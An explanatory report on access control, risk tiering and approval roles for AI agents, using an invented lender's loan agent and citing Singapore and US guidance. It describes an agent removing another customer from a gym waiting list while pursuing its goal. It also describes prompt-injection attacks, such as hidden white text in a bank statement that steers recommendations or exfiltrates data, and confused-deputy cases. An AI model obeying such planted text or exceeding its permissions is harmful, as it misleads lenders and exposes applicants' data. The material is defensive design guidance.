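# Access controls and approvals for AI agents that handle restricted data, regulated decisions or external commitments

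## What it means to give an AI agent access

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that plans several steps and acts through tools. The language model takes in and produces text. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, for example by querying a database or sending an email. There is no consensus on a stricter definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

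Access control, the part of computer security that determines who may read or change what, was first developed for employees and ordinary programs. Agents now need it too, because organisations are connecting them to live systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers only public repositories. A growing share of these tools take actions.

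The running example here is an invented lender that receives 1,000 personal-loan applications a month, averaging $10,000 each, for a total of about $10 million. Its agent reads the applications, bank statements and credit reports, and recommends approval or refusal. The lender could also let the agent send the loan offer.

### How text becomes a query, an email or a payment

A language model on its own can only produce text. An ordinary program, usually called the application or host, stands between that text and the lender's database. The lender's developers write or buy this program and give it a description of each tool, including its name, what it does and what inputs it needs. The application sends those descriptions to the model with the task.

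To get a credit report, for example, the model produces a short structured request containing the name of the credit-report tool and the applicant's number. The application recognises the format, runs the query and sends the result back to the model as text. The model then produces another request or a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes this exchange as a five-step conversation between application and model. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, states that the model never runs anything on its own.

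Emails and payments work the same way. A request to send an email contains a recipient, a subject and a body, and a request to pay contains an account number and an amount. As model output, both look much like a request for a harmless search. The three differ in the code the application runs when it receives them, and in the credentials (keys or tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity) it uses to run that code.

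This arrangement leaves a gap between the request and its execution, where most controls on agents operate. A policy enforcement point is software outside the model that checks each tool call against the rules and allows, blocks or holds it. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide there whether the agent has authority for each call. They include calls that read data as well as calls that write it, because an agent might read a sensitive file and then send an email, and the two steps together can leak the file even if no rule forbids either one alone.

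### Permissions and the two kinds of approval

A permission is a rule that lets a particular identity perform a particular operation on a particular thing. For example, a permission might let a loan agent read the credit report of anyone with an open application. A permission that simply lets the agent use the credit system is much looser, but easier for a hurried developer to set up.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. A cash machine authenticates a customer by card and PIN, then separately checks whether the account covers the withdrawal. With agents, the two are easy to confuse because a valid credential tends to give access to everything it protects. The credit system may correctly verify that a request came from the loan agent, even though the request concerns somebody who never applied for a loan. Surapani and colleagues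 add that a model's choice to call a tool does not count as authorization either, so something other than the model has to decide whether the call goes ahead.

People give approval at two points. Access approval is the decision, made before an agent is used, to grant it specific permissions for a specific purpose. Action approval is a person's decision, made while the agent is working, to allow one proposed action or plan. An approval gate is the point at which the system stops the agent until that person agrees. At the lender, access approval might let the agent read credit reports for open applications and prepare offers. For action approval, a loan officer would review one offer, including the applicant, amount and interest rate, and release it.

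Granting access and approving individual actions cannot replace each other. Whoever grants access in January cannot know which calls the agent will make in March, which is why Surapani and colleagues treat broad approval before work begins as a weak pattern. By the time an offer reaches the loan officer for approval, the agent has already read the data, and her refusal cannot undo that.

How well action approval works also depends heavily on what the approver sees. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a confirmation describe the action's external effect, including the recipients and the attachment, because an approver can't judge an action from a prompt with only the word "continue?"

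### Three conditions that call for stricter control

Many agents need only the care that any software needs. For example, an agent that sorts published news articles by subject can make many mistakes without doing much harm. An agent needs more care if it handles restricted data, regulated decisions or external commitments.

The agent's analysis may drive a regulated decision, meaning one whose process, reasons or outcome the law governs, such as granting credit or hiring. This includes decisions where a person makes the final choice, as well as fully automated ones. For example, if an agent scores 200 CVs and a recruiter interviews the ten highest, the candidate in fortieth place is rejected on the score alone, because nobody reads that CV.

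The agent may handle restricted data, which is information that law, contract or internal policy allows only certain people to use for certain purposes. A medical practice might have an agent read patients' notes to draft referral letters. Even if the agent changes nothing in the records and a doctor signs every letter, the notes have passed through a system that could disclose them. Simpler tools can be given this kind of access by accident. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

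The agent may also trigger an external commitment, an act that binds the organisation or that outsiders may rely on, such as an offer, payment, filing or public statement. For example, a shop's customer-service agent makes an external commitment when it emails a customer to promise an $80 refund. The shop has not paid yet, but the customer has the promise in writing and may act on it.

If the lender's agent sends offers, it handles restricted data, influences a regulated decision and makes an external commitment. Withholding the sending tool removes only the external commitment, because an agent that assesses credit needs financial records and some influence on the outcome to be useful.

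The most cautious official advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which say that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give it broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, that rules out the loan agent. But the same guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if no agents were going to attempt them. The guidance probably means that a use meeting any of the three conditions should be ruled out unless the organisation can justify it.

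### Why existing controls fit badly

Organisations know how to control employees, who have job descriptions, managers and something to lose, and ordinary software, which usually runs under a service account, a login for a program with fixed permissions. An agent logs in as a program does but has an employee's freedom to decide how to do a task, so controls designed for either one don't fully cover it.

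The first problem is that an agent chooses its own steps. Surapani and colleagues contrast it with a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against predefined resources. An engineer can read a payroll program and list what it will do, but an agent decides which calls to make as it works toward a goal, and the same prompt may lead to different actions on different days. The agent may also pursue the goal in a way nobody wanted. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an incident in which an assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list.

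If the lender's agent is asked to complete a loan file with a missing employer address, it might look for the address in another customer's records. The search will succeed if the agent's permissions cover those records. The usual answer is least privilege, the rule that an agent holds only the permissions its present task needs. This rule is harder to apply when nobody can list the needed actions in advance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, presents this difficulty to reviewers as an open question.

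Speed also makes supervision harder. If the loan agent makes ten tool calls per application, it makes 10,000 calls a month. A person who spent one minute reviewing each would need about 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. The agent might make them all in a weekend. If it misreads one bank's statement format, it can repeat the error for every customer of that bank before anyone opens a file. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, so people have to choose what to review, and software has to check the rest.

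### Hostile text

Employees regularly read hostile material and mostly recognise it, but agents do so much less reliably. In a prompt injection, an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. For example, a loan applicant could add a line to a bank statement, in white type on a white background, telling any system that reads it to recommend approval. A loan officer would not notice the line, but the agent would receive it with the rest of the text.

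In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses a similar example with a job applicant's CV. He wrote the post mainly to warn engineers who think they have met prompt injection before. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat whatever the form contains as data.

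A language model has no equivalent place for the barrier. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and the lender's instructions and the applicant's documents arrive in the same stream. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to instructions or by marking documents as data. But David C thinks it very possible that engineers will never be able to prevent prompt injection fully, as they can SQL injection. He wants risk owners to treat it as a residual risk, one that remains after controls are in place, and to consider dropping the use if they cannot tolerate that risk.

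He also estimates the damage by assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If a loan agent can only read one file and make a recommendation, the hidden line corrupts one recommendation. If the agent also has the sending tool, the same line may produce an offer that the lender has to honour. If it can search other customers' files, their data is also at risk. The same sentence in the bank statement can do more damage when the agent has more access, which is why David C puts more weight on fixed limits outside the model than on catching bad text on its way in.

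### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is a new form of an older failure called the confused deputy, in which someone with less authority than a program induces it to misuse its authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare stored its compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. The company gave the compiler permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one customer named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

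Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer who ran it and the company. It could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. The output code was correct when it was written, but it became dangerous when the company added a permission, even though the code had not changed. An agent can become dangerous in the same way when it gains a new tool.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the agent version exactly. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. A confused-deputy failure occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and

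(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access for its administrative work, so it answers. Authentication succeeds at every point because both the employee and the agent are who they claim to be.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally do not train models to question a requester's authority, so models are poorly equipped to catch this themselves. The requester may not even be a user. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a person asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one of the messages requests a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays.

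Limiting the agent to the permissions of whoever is asking, or whoever wrote the text it is reading, stops the salary request, and David C recommends a version of this rule. But a program sometimes legitimately needs access that the people it serves lack. Tymshare's compiler needed to write a statistics file that customers could not touch, and the loan agent needs to consult credit records that an applicant has no right to browse. The lender has to keep the applicant's authority separate from its own, so that an applicant's documents can inform a recommendation without directing how the agent uses the lender's access. Requests from staff need the same separation. If a clerk with no right to see credit reports asks the agent for one, the query should fail, and it can fail reliably only if the system checking it receives the clerk's identity as well as the agent's.

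## Deciding which uses need stricter controls

An organisation that receives fifty proposals for new agents cannot study each one as closely as the lender should study its loan agent. It needs an intake procedure that sorts proposals by risk before anyone grants access. The team that wants the agent describes it, and an assessor assigns it to a risk tier, which determines how much review it gets. The assessor usually comes from a control function, a team such as compliance, privacy or security that assesses risk independently of the business.

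The procedure has five steps:

1. The team registers the agent in a central inventory and names someone who answers for it.
2. The team states the agent's purpose.
3. The team lists the data the agent can read, the tools it can call and everyone who can receive its output.
4. The assessor checks whether the use involves restricted data, a regulated decision or an external commitment.
5. The assessor assigns a tier, after considering how the answers combine.

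### Describing the agent

Someone unfamiliar with the agent should be able to learn from its inventory entry what it is for and whom to call about it. In a November 2025 draft, Singapore's financial regulator proposed that firms record details including each AI system's purpose, scope, data, dependencies, risk rating and roles, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*.

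A stated purpose is useful only if it excludes some uses. "Supporting the lending team" is too broad because it would cover almost any request. A more useful purpose is "comparing complete personal-loan applications with the lender's criteria and giving a loan officer a recommendation with reasons". This excludes business loans, debt collection and marketing, so anyone can tell when the agent has moved beyond it.

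The list of data should include everything the tools can return, whether or not the team expects to use it. If the lender's search tool can open any customer's file, the entry should read "all customer files", even though each task needs only one. Such a list would have shown that the calendar bot could see everybody's meetings.

Teams often undercount recipients. The loan officer receives the agent's recommendation, but if the lender rents its model from an outside company, that company receives the text of every bank statement the agent reads. The agent's logs may hold the same text, so anyone who can open the logs is a recipient too.

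### Testing the three conditions

For restricted data, the assessor checks whether any tool can return information that only certain people may use, and whether everyone who receives it is one of those people. She also checks whether the agent keeps memory between sessions, which IMDA treats as an added risk when the agent can store sensitive data in it.

For external commitments, she asks whether anything the agent produces can reach an outsider before a staff member has read it. This can happen even if the agent has no email tool. For example, the loan agent can make offers by changing an application's status to "approved" in a database if an older program posts an offer letter overnight to everyone with that status.

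Regulated decisions are harder to spot, because teams tend to describe the agent's output as a draft. The assessor needs to know whether staff follow the draft so regularly that it determines the outcome in practice, which can also change how the law classifies the decision. Before launch, the best evidence is often the staffing plan. Suppose the lender's officers take 20 minutes to assess a file without the agent, or about 333 hours a month for 1,000 files. If the proposal allows 80 hours a month after launch, officers will have less than five minutes per file. They can't read three months of bank statements in that time, so they will mostly be accepting the agent's recommendations.

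After launch, the lender can count how often officers change a recommendation. IMDA suggests tracking this override rate and the time each review takes, since a low rate or a short time may mean that people are approving without checking. A low rate may also mean that the agent's recommendations are good. To tell the two apart, the lender could have officers decide 200 files without seeing the recommendation. Suppose they disagree with the agent on 16 of them, or 8%, but change only 1% of recommendations when they can see them. Then the agent is in effect deciding roughly 70 files a month that an officer working alone would probably have decided differently. The officer may have been wrong in some of those cases.

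Calling an agent's output a "draft" does little to establish how strict its controls should be, as a case study from the Singaporean bank OCBC shows. The bank's private banking subsidiary uses agents to read tax submissions, property documents and other papers, and to draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth. IMDA describes the system as decision support only, with people reviewing the work at critical points and giving final approval. The agents also start work only when a predefined workflow triggers them. These limits matter, but an assessor would still want to know how often reviewers change a memo, which the case study doesn't report.

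### Factors that raise the impact or the likelihood of harm

The three conditions identify which uses need attention, but not how serious each one is. To assess this, IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable the harm is), and lists factors that affect each.

Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, how wide a range of actions it can take, and whether anyone can reverse them. Likelihood depends on how freely the agent chooses its steps, how complex the task is, and how far outside systems expose it to attack. Version 1.5 of the framework, the current one, adds two likelihood factors to the January 2026 IMDA version. The first is whether an outside party provides or operates the agent, which can limit what the organisation sees and controls. The second is how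 complex the whole system is, for example when several agents hand work to each other.

Version 1.5 also explains reversibility better. A change may be hard to undo if it triggers an obligation such as a contract or a sale. At the lender, a clerk can delete a mistaken offer from the database, but the applicant still has the email and may have put down a deposit on a car. The assessor should therefore ask what happens outside the organisation after an action, as well as whether the software can undo it.

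IMDA does not assign weights to the factors, so an organisation has to decide how to combine them, and simply adding them up gives bad answers.

### Why separate scores mislead

IMDA lists external systems as a factor in both impact and likelihood. An agent that can send data to an outside service can leak it, which increases impact, and one that reads outside material may encounter a prompt injection, which increases likelihood. If an agent does both and also holds private data, a prompt injection could cause it to leak that data, a risk that neither entry shows on its own.

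Suppose an assessor gives one point each for private data, untrusted input and an outgoing channel. An agent with two points then looks two-thirds as risky as an agent with three. For one important kind of harm, theft of data by prompt injection, that is wrong. The thief needs private data to steal, a way to get instructions to the agent and a way to get the data out. If any of these is missing, the theft fails, so the scores behave more like a product than a sum:

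1 × 1 × 0 = 0, but 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

The zero applies only to that route. An agent without an outgoing channel can still give a corrupted recommendation, and staff can still misuse the information it shows them.

The lender's agent starts with two of the three elements, because an applicant's bank statement is both private data and untrusted input. Even a small addition, such as an email tool for requesting missing documents, could allow a hidden instruction in one statement to make the agent send other applicants' statements to a stranger. A web search tool might have the same effect, since the agent could include a customer's details in the search terms it sends to an outside company.

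IMDA recommends taint tracing to find such routes. The assessor maps all the workflows and follows untrusted data through them. At the lender, she would start from the uploaded statement, mark the model as exposed once it reads the statement, and then mark every tool the model can call afterwards. If one of those tools can reach private data and another can send text outside, the route is complete.

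The map also shows where to cut access. Stability Solutions, a company that runs 26 internal agents with wide access to its information, treated its first public-facing agent as a higher risk. According to IMDA, it gave that agent a specially selected dataset and had employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent received them. Restricting the data is probably the more reliable measure, because the agent can't leak files it doesn't have, even if employees miss a hostile message.

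Errors in regulated decisions are also harder to correct when the agent can make external commitments. An officer has a chance to correct an agent's wrong recommendation to refuse a loan, but if the agent also sends the refusal, the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by the time anyone notices.

### Assigning a tier

Dayos, a business automation company, replaced its internal IT help-desk software with an agent that reads every support ticket. Before launch, IMDA reports, Dayos sorted the types of ticket into tiers by scoring each on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

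About 60% of tickets, including password resets and status enquiries, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30%, such as corrections to links between systems, went into a middle tier. For these, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and the release of new software to live systems.

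Dayos sorts tasks, rather than whole agents, into tiers, so the controls on dangerous tickets don't restrict the agent's work on harmless ones. IMDA's account says that errors in the lowest tier cause no lasting damage because staff can correct them, but this is doubtful. If an impostor persuades the agent to reset an employee's password, a second reset locks him out but can't undo his access to anything he read in the meantime. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rates, so it is better evidence that the scheme is workable than that it is safe.

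The lender could use four tiers:

- Tier 1 covers uses that meet none of the three conditions. They can go ahead under a standing approval.
- Tier 2 covers uses that handle restricted data but neither influence a regulated decision nor reach outsiders. The assessor checks the data, tools and recipients.
- Tier 3 covers uses that influence a regulated decision or can make an external commitment. They need a full review.
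- Tier 4 covers uses that combine private data, untrusted input and an outgoing channel, or that both influence a regulated decision and communicate the result. The lender refuses them unless someone with authority over the risk accepts a written case for an exception.

The most serious answer sets the tier, so a harmless purpose does not lower the tier of an agent with a dangerous tool. Refusing Tier 4 uses by default partly reflects the cautious advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, without banning every use that involves a customer's file.

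| Version of the loan agent | What it does | Conditions met | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Checks that a file is complete and lists the applicant's income and debts | Restricted data | 2 |
| Recommend | Also recommends approval or refusal to a loan officer | Restricted data, regulated decision | 3 |
| Send offers | Also emails offers to applicants | All three | 4 |

The read-only version is the most likely to be placed in too low a tier. If it leaves out an applicant's second job and the officer relies on its list of income, the omission may determine the outcome of the application. It belongs in Tier 2 only if officers still read the documents themselves.

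The lender should base the tier on inherent risk, the risk before controls. Otherwise a team could get a light review by promising safeguards that it has not built yet. The Singapore regulator's draft, as Mondaq describes it, covered both inherent risk and residual risk, the risk left after controls. The lender can use the inherent rating to decide how closely to review the agent, and the residual rating to see how much risk it would be accepting. If the team drops the email tool altogether, the assessor should rate the agent again, because that is a different use.

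### What Singapore expects of financial firms

IMDA's framework is for organisations of any kind, but the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), also supervises the country's financial institutions. In its draft Guidelines on AI Risk Management, MAS (2025) proposed that firms rate AI uses by impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance has no direct counterpart among IMDA's factors, and it is relevant to whether officers follow a draft too regularly.

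According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, says the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the life of a system take effect on 7 October 2028. A lender in Singapore would therefore need its inventory and risk assessments ready a year before the deadline for testing and monitoring.

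The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that, under the guidelines, basic policies such as restricting the entry of client information are enough where poor performance is unlikely to have a material adverse impact. Examples include proofreading emails and summarising notes of internal meetings. Credit decisions require stricter scrutiny, so the version of the loan agent that only makes recommendations would rank high even though it sends nothing.

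A test based on poor performance works better for chatbots than for agents. An email assistant with access to a whole mailbox could proofread perfectly and still forward a confidential message because of a prompt injection. The lighter controls make sense for such an assistant only if the restriction on client information covers what it can open as well as what staff type into it.

The regulator plans to consult firms in 2027 on further guidance for agents, The Business Times reports. According to Fintech News Singapore, it had earlier declined to commit to requiring SAFR, a proposed framework for authorising agents' actions as they work.

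### How uses escape the right tier

A team can split one use into several small ones. The lender's team might register a document reader, a scoring agent and an email agent as three separate proposals. The scoring agent would still land in Tier 3, but no single entry would show that malicious text in a bank statement could pass through all three agents and into an outgoing email. The team may not be trying to hide anything, since IMDA advises using several agents with narrow roles instead of a single all-powerful one, which is good security practice. The assessor should accept the split design but treat agents that share data or pass work to each other as one use when assigning the tier.

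An agent's purpose can also expand after approval. The loan agent might start with personal loans, then take on small-business loans because the documents look similar, then rank overdue accounts for collection. Each step seems too small to justify a new form. IMDA recommends clear triggers for reviewing changes. For the lender, these should include any new tool, data source, type of recipient, customer group or model. If management cuts each officer's time per file from 20 minutes to five, that should also trigger a review, because the agent then decides more even though the software hasn't changed.

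Some agents never enter the inventory. An employee may install one, or a supplier may add one to a product the organisation already uses. IMDA recommends that one central system issue and track all agent identities, so that the organisation can see what it has and remove what it no longer needs. This works for agents that need their own credentials, but an agent running under an employee's login can look like the employee. To find such agents, the lender would also have to check software purchases, expense claims and network traffic.

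IMDA reports that the pharmaceutical company MSD confines agents built into purchased software to the supplier's own product unless the company decides otherwise. An agent in a sales program can then work with the sales records there, but it cannot reach MSD's other systems just because the supplier switched on a new feature.

### Keeping intake fast enough to use

Some managers will object that intake makes these problems worse. If a team waits two months for permission to summarise public reports, somebody will probably use a personal account instead, and the organisation will know less than if it had no procedure. This objection is strong for low-risk uses, where the delay does more harm than the review can prevent.

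The usual approach is to approve common low-risk patterns in advance. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency based on factors such as their permissions, data and human oversight. According to IMDA, agents at the lower levels go through a lightweight process, those at the middle levels get an established impact assessment, and those at the higher levels are reviewed for how they fit the company's systems, with testing where appropriate.

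Patterns can save months of an assessor's time. If a full review takes three working days, fifty proposals take 150 days, or about seven months. If thirty of them fit a pattern, only the other twenty need a full review, which takes 60 days. At the lender, one pattern might allow any agent that reads only published material, has no memory between sessions and returns its answer only to the person who asked. The team would still register the agent, but could start the same day.

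Patterns work best when software can check them. If a pattern is only a promise on a form, hurried teams will learn what to write to get approved. If the lender instead gives agents approved under the pattern credentials that cannot open customer files, a team gains little by making its proposal sound safer than it is.

Advance approval helps less with uses in the higher tiers, where staff may feel the most pressure. A loan officer with forty files waiting might paste a bank statement into a public chatbot while the lender is still reviewing its own agent. The lender can't safely skip that review, but it can release the read-only version first, so she has a permitted tool for the part of the job that takes her longest.

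## Who must approve access, and what they approve

After a full review of the loan agent, one named person should approve its access. This person, the risk owner, answers for the harm a use may cause and has authority to accept or refuse that risk. At the lender, the risk owner is the head of personal lending. She can't judge the law, the software and the agent's accuracy alone, so others examine those and report to her.

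### The question each role answers

| Role | Question | What the lender might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Is the benefit worth the harm that may remain? | Faster decisions justify a few errors, up to a limit |
| Data owner | May this agent use this information for this purpose? | The credit bureau's contract allows lending decisions but not marketing |
| System owner | Can the system holding the data support this access safely? | The customer database can't limit a search to one file |
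| Legal and compliance | Does the law allow the use, and what duties come with it? | The lender must be able to explain a refusal to the applicant |
| Privacy | Does the agent use or keep more personal data than it needs? | The model's supplier keeps bank statements after the agent has read them |
| Security | How could someone misuse the agent, and how far would the damage spread? | A hidden line in a statement can change a recommendation |
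| Model risk | How often is the agent wrong, and about whom? | The agent tends to miss income from second jobs |

People often confuse the data owner with the system owner. The lender's head of credit may decide who can use credit reports, while an engineer runs the database that stores them. The engineer can confirm that the agent's login works, but she has no authority to approve its access to the reports.

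The control functions also look for different faults, so an agent can satisfy one and fail another. For example, a supplier might store bank statements securely but keep them a year longer than the lender told applicants. *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has separate parts on privacy, compliance, security and model risk. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the privacy part covers retention, deletion and suppliers' use of data. The security part includes the risk that an attacker could exploit an agent's broad permissions.

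### Bringing reviewers in before the design is fixed

The lender should consult each person while the answer can still change the design:

- The risk owner and data owner come in when the team writes the purpose, before anyone builds anything.
- Legal, compliance and privacy come in before the team chooses its data and its model supplier.
- Security and the system owner come in before the team chooses tools and connects them.
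- Model risk comes in before the team collects test files, so that it can set some aside. Otherwise the team may adjust the agent until it does well on the same files that are supposed to test it.

Suppose the team spends six months building around a search tool that can open any customer's file, and the security team objects a week before launch. Restricting the tool would mean rebuilding every task that uses it. Managers will be tempted to just instruct the agent not to open other files, but a prompt injection could override that instruction. In the first week, the team could have built a tool that accepts an application number and returns only that application's file, probably with little extra work.

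Reviewers who are involved early may be reluctant to criticise a design they helped choose. The lender can reduce this problem by having reviewers set requirements and letting the team decide how to meet them. It can also split the approval into stages. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC framework mentions approval authority at "meaningful lifecycle gates". For example, an early approval might let the team build with invented customer records, and a later one might let the agent read real ones.

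### Assessing a risk and accepting it

One person should assess a risk and another should decide whether to accept it. The assessor estimates what may go wrong, how often and how badly, and the person who accepts the risk agrees to answer for the consequences. They need to be different people because someone who is good at finding faults in software doesn't necessarily know how much bad lending a business should tolerate.

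Suppose the model risk team runs the agent on 200 closed files and finds ten wrong recommendations, or 5%. At 1,000 applications a month, that is about 50 wrong recommendations. If officers catch four out of five, ten wrong decisions remain, on loans worth about $100,000 in total. A sample of 200 is small, so the true error rate could plausibly be between 2.7% and 9%, which would leave five to 18 wrong decisions a month. The assumption that officers catch four out of five is even less certain, because people who usually get good recommendations tend to check them less.

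The model risk team reports those numbers and their weaknesses, and the head of lending then decides whether the time saved is worth that many mistakes. The risk of those mistakes is residual risk, which US regulators don't expect firms to eliminate. Four US agencies recently proposed new guidance on outside suppliers that makes accepting residual risk one of its four components, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. Under the proposal, a bank may accept some risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited. Comments were due by 16 November 2026.

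A manager should accept a risk only if her authority covers all the harm it could cause. The head of lending, for example, can accept loan losses within her budget, but not the risk that the agent will disrupt a payment system shared with other departments, because that harm would fall on people who don't report to her. Someone with authority over all the affected departments has to make that decision.

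Nobody can accept a clear breach of the law. If the lender's lawyers conclude that a use is illegal, the team has to change it or drop it. More often, a lawyer thinks a use is probably legal but can't be sure, and a sufficiently senior manager can accept that uncertainty. Applicants also bear part of the harm, because some people who would have repaid will be wrongly refused. The head of lending can't consent on their behalf, but by signing she takes responsibility for what happens to them.

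### Requesters and disagreements

The product manager who requests the agent should not approve its access. She wants it to launch, her bonus may depend on it, and she is likely to assume the design works as she intended. Requiring a second person's approval also makes fraud harder, because someone who steals the requester's login can't use it to grant the agent access.

The risk owner often wants the agent too, which weakens this separation. If officers' time falls from 333 hours a month to 250, the head of lending has 83 more of their hours for other work. The control functions therefore must be able to delay an approval without her permission. If she proposed the agent, her manager should accept the risk. A small firm can combine some roles, for example by having one lawyer cover compliance and privacy, but the person who builds the agent still shouldn't assess it.

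Reviewers and the business will sometimes disagree. Suppose the privacy reviewer thinks two months of bank statements are enough, but the head of lending wants three so that the agent can spot irregular income. They should first try to settle it with evidence, perhaps by running the agent on closed files with two months of statements and then with three. If the results are unclear, each side writes a one-page argument and the chief risk officer decides within ten working days. If he overrules the privacy reviewer, he accepts the added privacy risk and the objection stays on record.

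The agent gets no access to the disputed data until he decides, so the team can't get access by prolonging the argument. The deadline protects the team, because without it a control function could block a proposal by never replying.

### What US bank regulators ask for

US regulators call this kind of independent criticism "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on 17 April 2026, describes it as critical analysis by objective experts, from a model's development through to its monitoring. The experts need the knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. A junior developer on the loan agent's team may understand the agent better than anyone but lack the independence and standing to challenge it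 effectively.

SR 26-2 keeps this principle but drops many of the provisions that supported it. The 2011 guidance it replaced called for a review of each model at least annually and suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The 2011 guidance also directed boards or their delegates to approve model risk policies every year. The new guidance has none of these provisions, and the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends more on its rigour than on organisational structure. That is reasonable, but it leaves a reviewer with less to cite when a manager wants to skip her review. The lender could keep a fixed review date for that reason alone.

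SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their general risk management and governance practices to choose controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical credit score but not the agent that reads it.

Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that general risk-management expectations for banks still apply to their AI agents. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also argues that banks must still deal with the risks. The other reading is that the agencies left a gap. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, bankers must resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, themselves.

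Both readings are partly right. Banks still have the duty, but SR 26-2 doesn't specify what evidence would satisfy it. Examiners are not treating agents as exempt. In June 2026, unnamed sources told Reuters that examiners were asking whether AI tools could reach data beyond their authorised limits, as CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports. By October, examiners were also asking how banks limit and approve agents' actions and how banks can shut agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

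When the agencies released SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". There was no sign of it by early December. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has published a request about its IT examinations that mentions agentic AI. That request is separate from the promised joint request on model risk.

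The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap. Morrison Foerster report that it covers naming accountable executives and an owner for each use. But it creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published separate questions and document lists for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

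The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The example lender receives applications for about $120 million a year, so even without the exclusion it would probably use the guidance as a source of good practice.

### The MindForge handbook

Singapore's toolkit, by contrast, covers traditional, generative and agentic AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published it in March 2026, and it was written by Project MindForge, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. The main handbook has 17 recommendations, called Considerations, each with suggested practices, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*. One of the handbook's four sections covers how a firm should oversee AI and who is responsible for that oversight. The consortium also wrote an executive handbook, described in Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases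 comprehensive AI risk management handbook*.

The handbook puts the MAS guidelines on AI risk into practice. According to Hogan Lovells, MAS's draft guidelines made the board and senior management collectively responsible for making sure the firm's risk framework is adequate. MAS also asked firms to give the people who monitor AI the skills and authority to do it. The responsibility of the board and senior management adds a level above the roles in the table. The lender's board would decide who may approve agents and how much risk each approver can accept, but it wouldn't approve the loan agent itself.

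The handbook is not binding, and firms can adapt it to their size. A small lender's version could probably fit on two pages, provided it names people and spending limits.

### What outside suppliers must show

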